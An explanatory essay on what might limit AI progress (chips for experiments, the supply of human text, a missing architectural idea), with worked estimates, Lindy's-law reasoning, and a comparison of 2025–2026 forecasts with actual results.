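Good judgment could make up for some of the missing experiments. If an AI system chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as much compute as a human expert to reach the same conclusion, switching to it would help a company short of chips as much as doubling its compute for experiments.

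But skill at small experiments may not carry over to large ones. A shortage of chips would probably slow automated research without stopping it, and the slowdown would be worst if the important discoveries showed up only in very large models.

### Running out of text

Developers can't speed up human writing by spending more, the way they can buy more chips. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. A 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that the largest training sets would match it between 2026 and 2032. The forecast date moved later partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to replace much of the "high-quality" text, and had found that models benefit from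 training on the same text more than once.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \times (3 \times 10^{14}) = 2.7 \times 10^{28}$$

Outside estimates put the training compute of the biggest models of 2026 as high as about $10^{27}$ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will need all of that text in about two years, or sooner if they train smaller models on more of it. So the revised forecast may well come true.

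The limited supply of human text matters less than it seemed to in 2022, because developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and using computers. It also notes that most of what models know still comes from human text. A model can learn to reason better about contract law through practice, but it still has to learn the law itself from text.

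The shortage is worse outside language. Several new companies are building world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. The best training data would be first-person video of ordinary chores, but very little of it exists, so startups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Transformer also compares a Florida teenager, who has to log 50 supervised hours to get a driver's license, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice.

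People who made data arguments like this before measured the supply of only one kind of data. Lenat counted the assertions his staff could type, and web text later replaced most of them. Problems with checkable answers now replace some of the text. This works well in mathematics and programming, but a program can't easily check whether somebody comforted a friend well or chose a good business strategy. If data does become a bottleneck, it will probably do so first in work like that.

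### The missing idea

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun said before he left Meta that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer reports that LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion to work on world models, and that David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised a similar sum for systems that learn from experience without imitating people. Sutton, who taught Silver, has much the same aim at Oak Lab.

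Their strongest argument is that today's models stop learning when training ends. An employee can learn from mistakes, and after a year knows the job in a way no newcomer does. A language model can keep notes, but its parameters stay the same. One reader of Astral Codex Ten cited an argument by Steven Byrnes that developers can't turn a system trained by imitation into a real continual learner afterward, because it has to learn continually from the start. Another replied that models already learn by practice as well as imitation, and that companies have little reason to solve the problem while they release a new model every few months.

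Some heads of AI companies partly agree with the skeptics. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sees about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting that researchers will find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The title overstates this a little, since Altman could expect a breakthrough without thinking one is necessary.

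In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new idea and asks how long that would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In a simple version, if $t$ years have passed since the last big idea, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

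$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

The transformer came out nine years ago. The formula gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years, and a one in four chance within three. For an idea as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after about five years. So someone who thinks language models are a dead end should still take early dates for AGI seriously.

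The formula also gives a one in four chance that the next idea as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years to arrive. It is a poor guide to any single case. In 2009, 42 years after the previous idea on Alexander's list, it would have given modern deep learning about a 2 percent chance of arriving within a year.

Alexander also argues that companies ignore new approaches because scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing proposals, and then more progress. He points out that much of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and the computers needed for that now exist. This is plausible, but picking the right proposal may take longer than a few months. As gwern noted, the most general methods often look worst at small scale. The chief executive of one company that builds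 world models compares today's versions to GPT-2, and world models need kinds of data that hardly exist yet.

By 2023 the transformer had put the field roughly four years ahead of where it would have been with LSTMs. If the next new architecture helps about as much, doing without it would delay progress by some years, and more compute could eventually make up the delay. LeCun and Sutton make a stronger claim, that no amount of compute will give today's models the missing ability.

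McCarthy and Brooks made claims of that kind about Go and object recognition. Both problems required new techniques, but researchers found them within neural networks and didn't need the new theory that Brooks expected. That record should lower our confidence in the stronger claim, but it can't refute the claim. A skeptic could make the claim testable by naming a task. For example, an agent might have to work at one company for a year and become as useful as a person who had spent that year there, without its developer retraining it.

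### Too fast or too slow?

Few people overestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

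*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted some of the fastest progress of any forecast, with AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this figure to 75 percent.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
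| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
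| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Todd explains two of his own mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the change didn't last. He also misread low test scores. A model that goes from 2 to 4 percent has doubled the number of problems it solves, so the gain is closer to a rise from 10 to 20 percent than to one from 10 to 12.

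These results don't justify moving every forecast earlier. Most of the errors in the table come from the faster trend after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Kurzweil's predictions show that it is just as easy to forecast too early when a trend slows down.

### Judging the next bottleneck

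Anyone who calls an input the bottleneck should say whether it is scarce now, will arrive last, or would help most if it came sooner. Legg conflated these in 2009, when he thought computing power was no longer the issue. A company today can urgently need chips even if the last thing AGI requires turns out to be a new idea.

It also helps to check the units. Moravec's rate left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra's totals included. Similarly, a claim that the world is running out of text means little without figures for how many tokens there are and how large a model developers want to train on them.

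Moravec's $1,000 condition shows why forecasts shouldn't assume fixed budgets. Cotra let budgets grow and roughly foresaw the data center boom. But the case for assuming such growth weakens with time. If the largest training run costs $500 million now and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about $260 billion in five years. Industry spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, so a single company could hardly pay that much for one model, and money could then become a limit.

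Before accepting that a shortage will stop progress, we should ask what developers would do instead. Hanson was right that AI would need enormous amounts of content, but he didn't expect ordinary text to supply it. Some shortages have no such workaround. Without ImageNet, AlexNet's builders could not have made up for the missing data by buying more graphics cards.

Finally, forecasters should spread their belief over several constraints. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, complained that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which made her model overconfident. The same goes for bottlenecks. Suppose chips, electricity, text and new ideas each have a 20 percent chance of delaying AGI by ten years, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is

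$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

If developers have a 50 percent chance of working around each shortage, the figure falls to 34 percent. Either way, a forecaster who looked only at chips would have estimated 20 percent or less.
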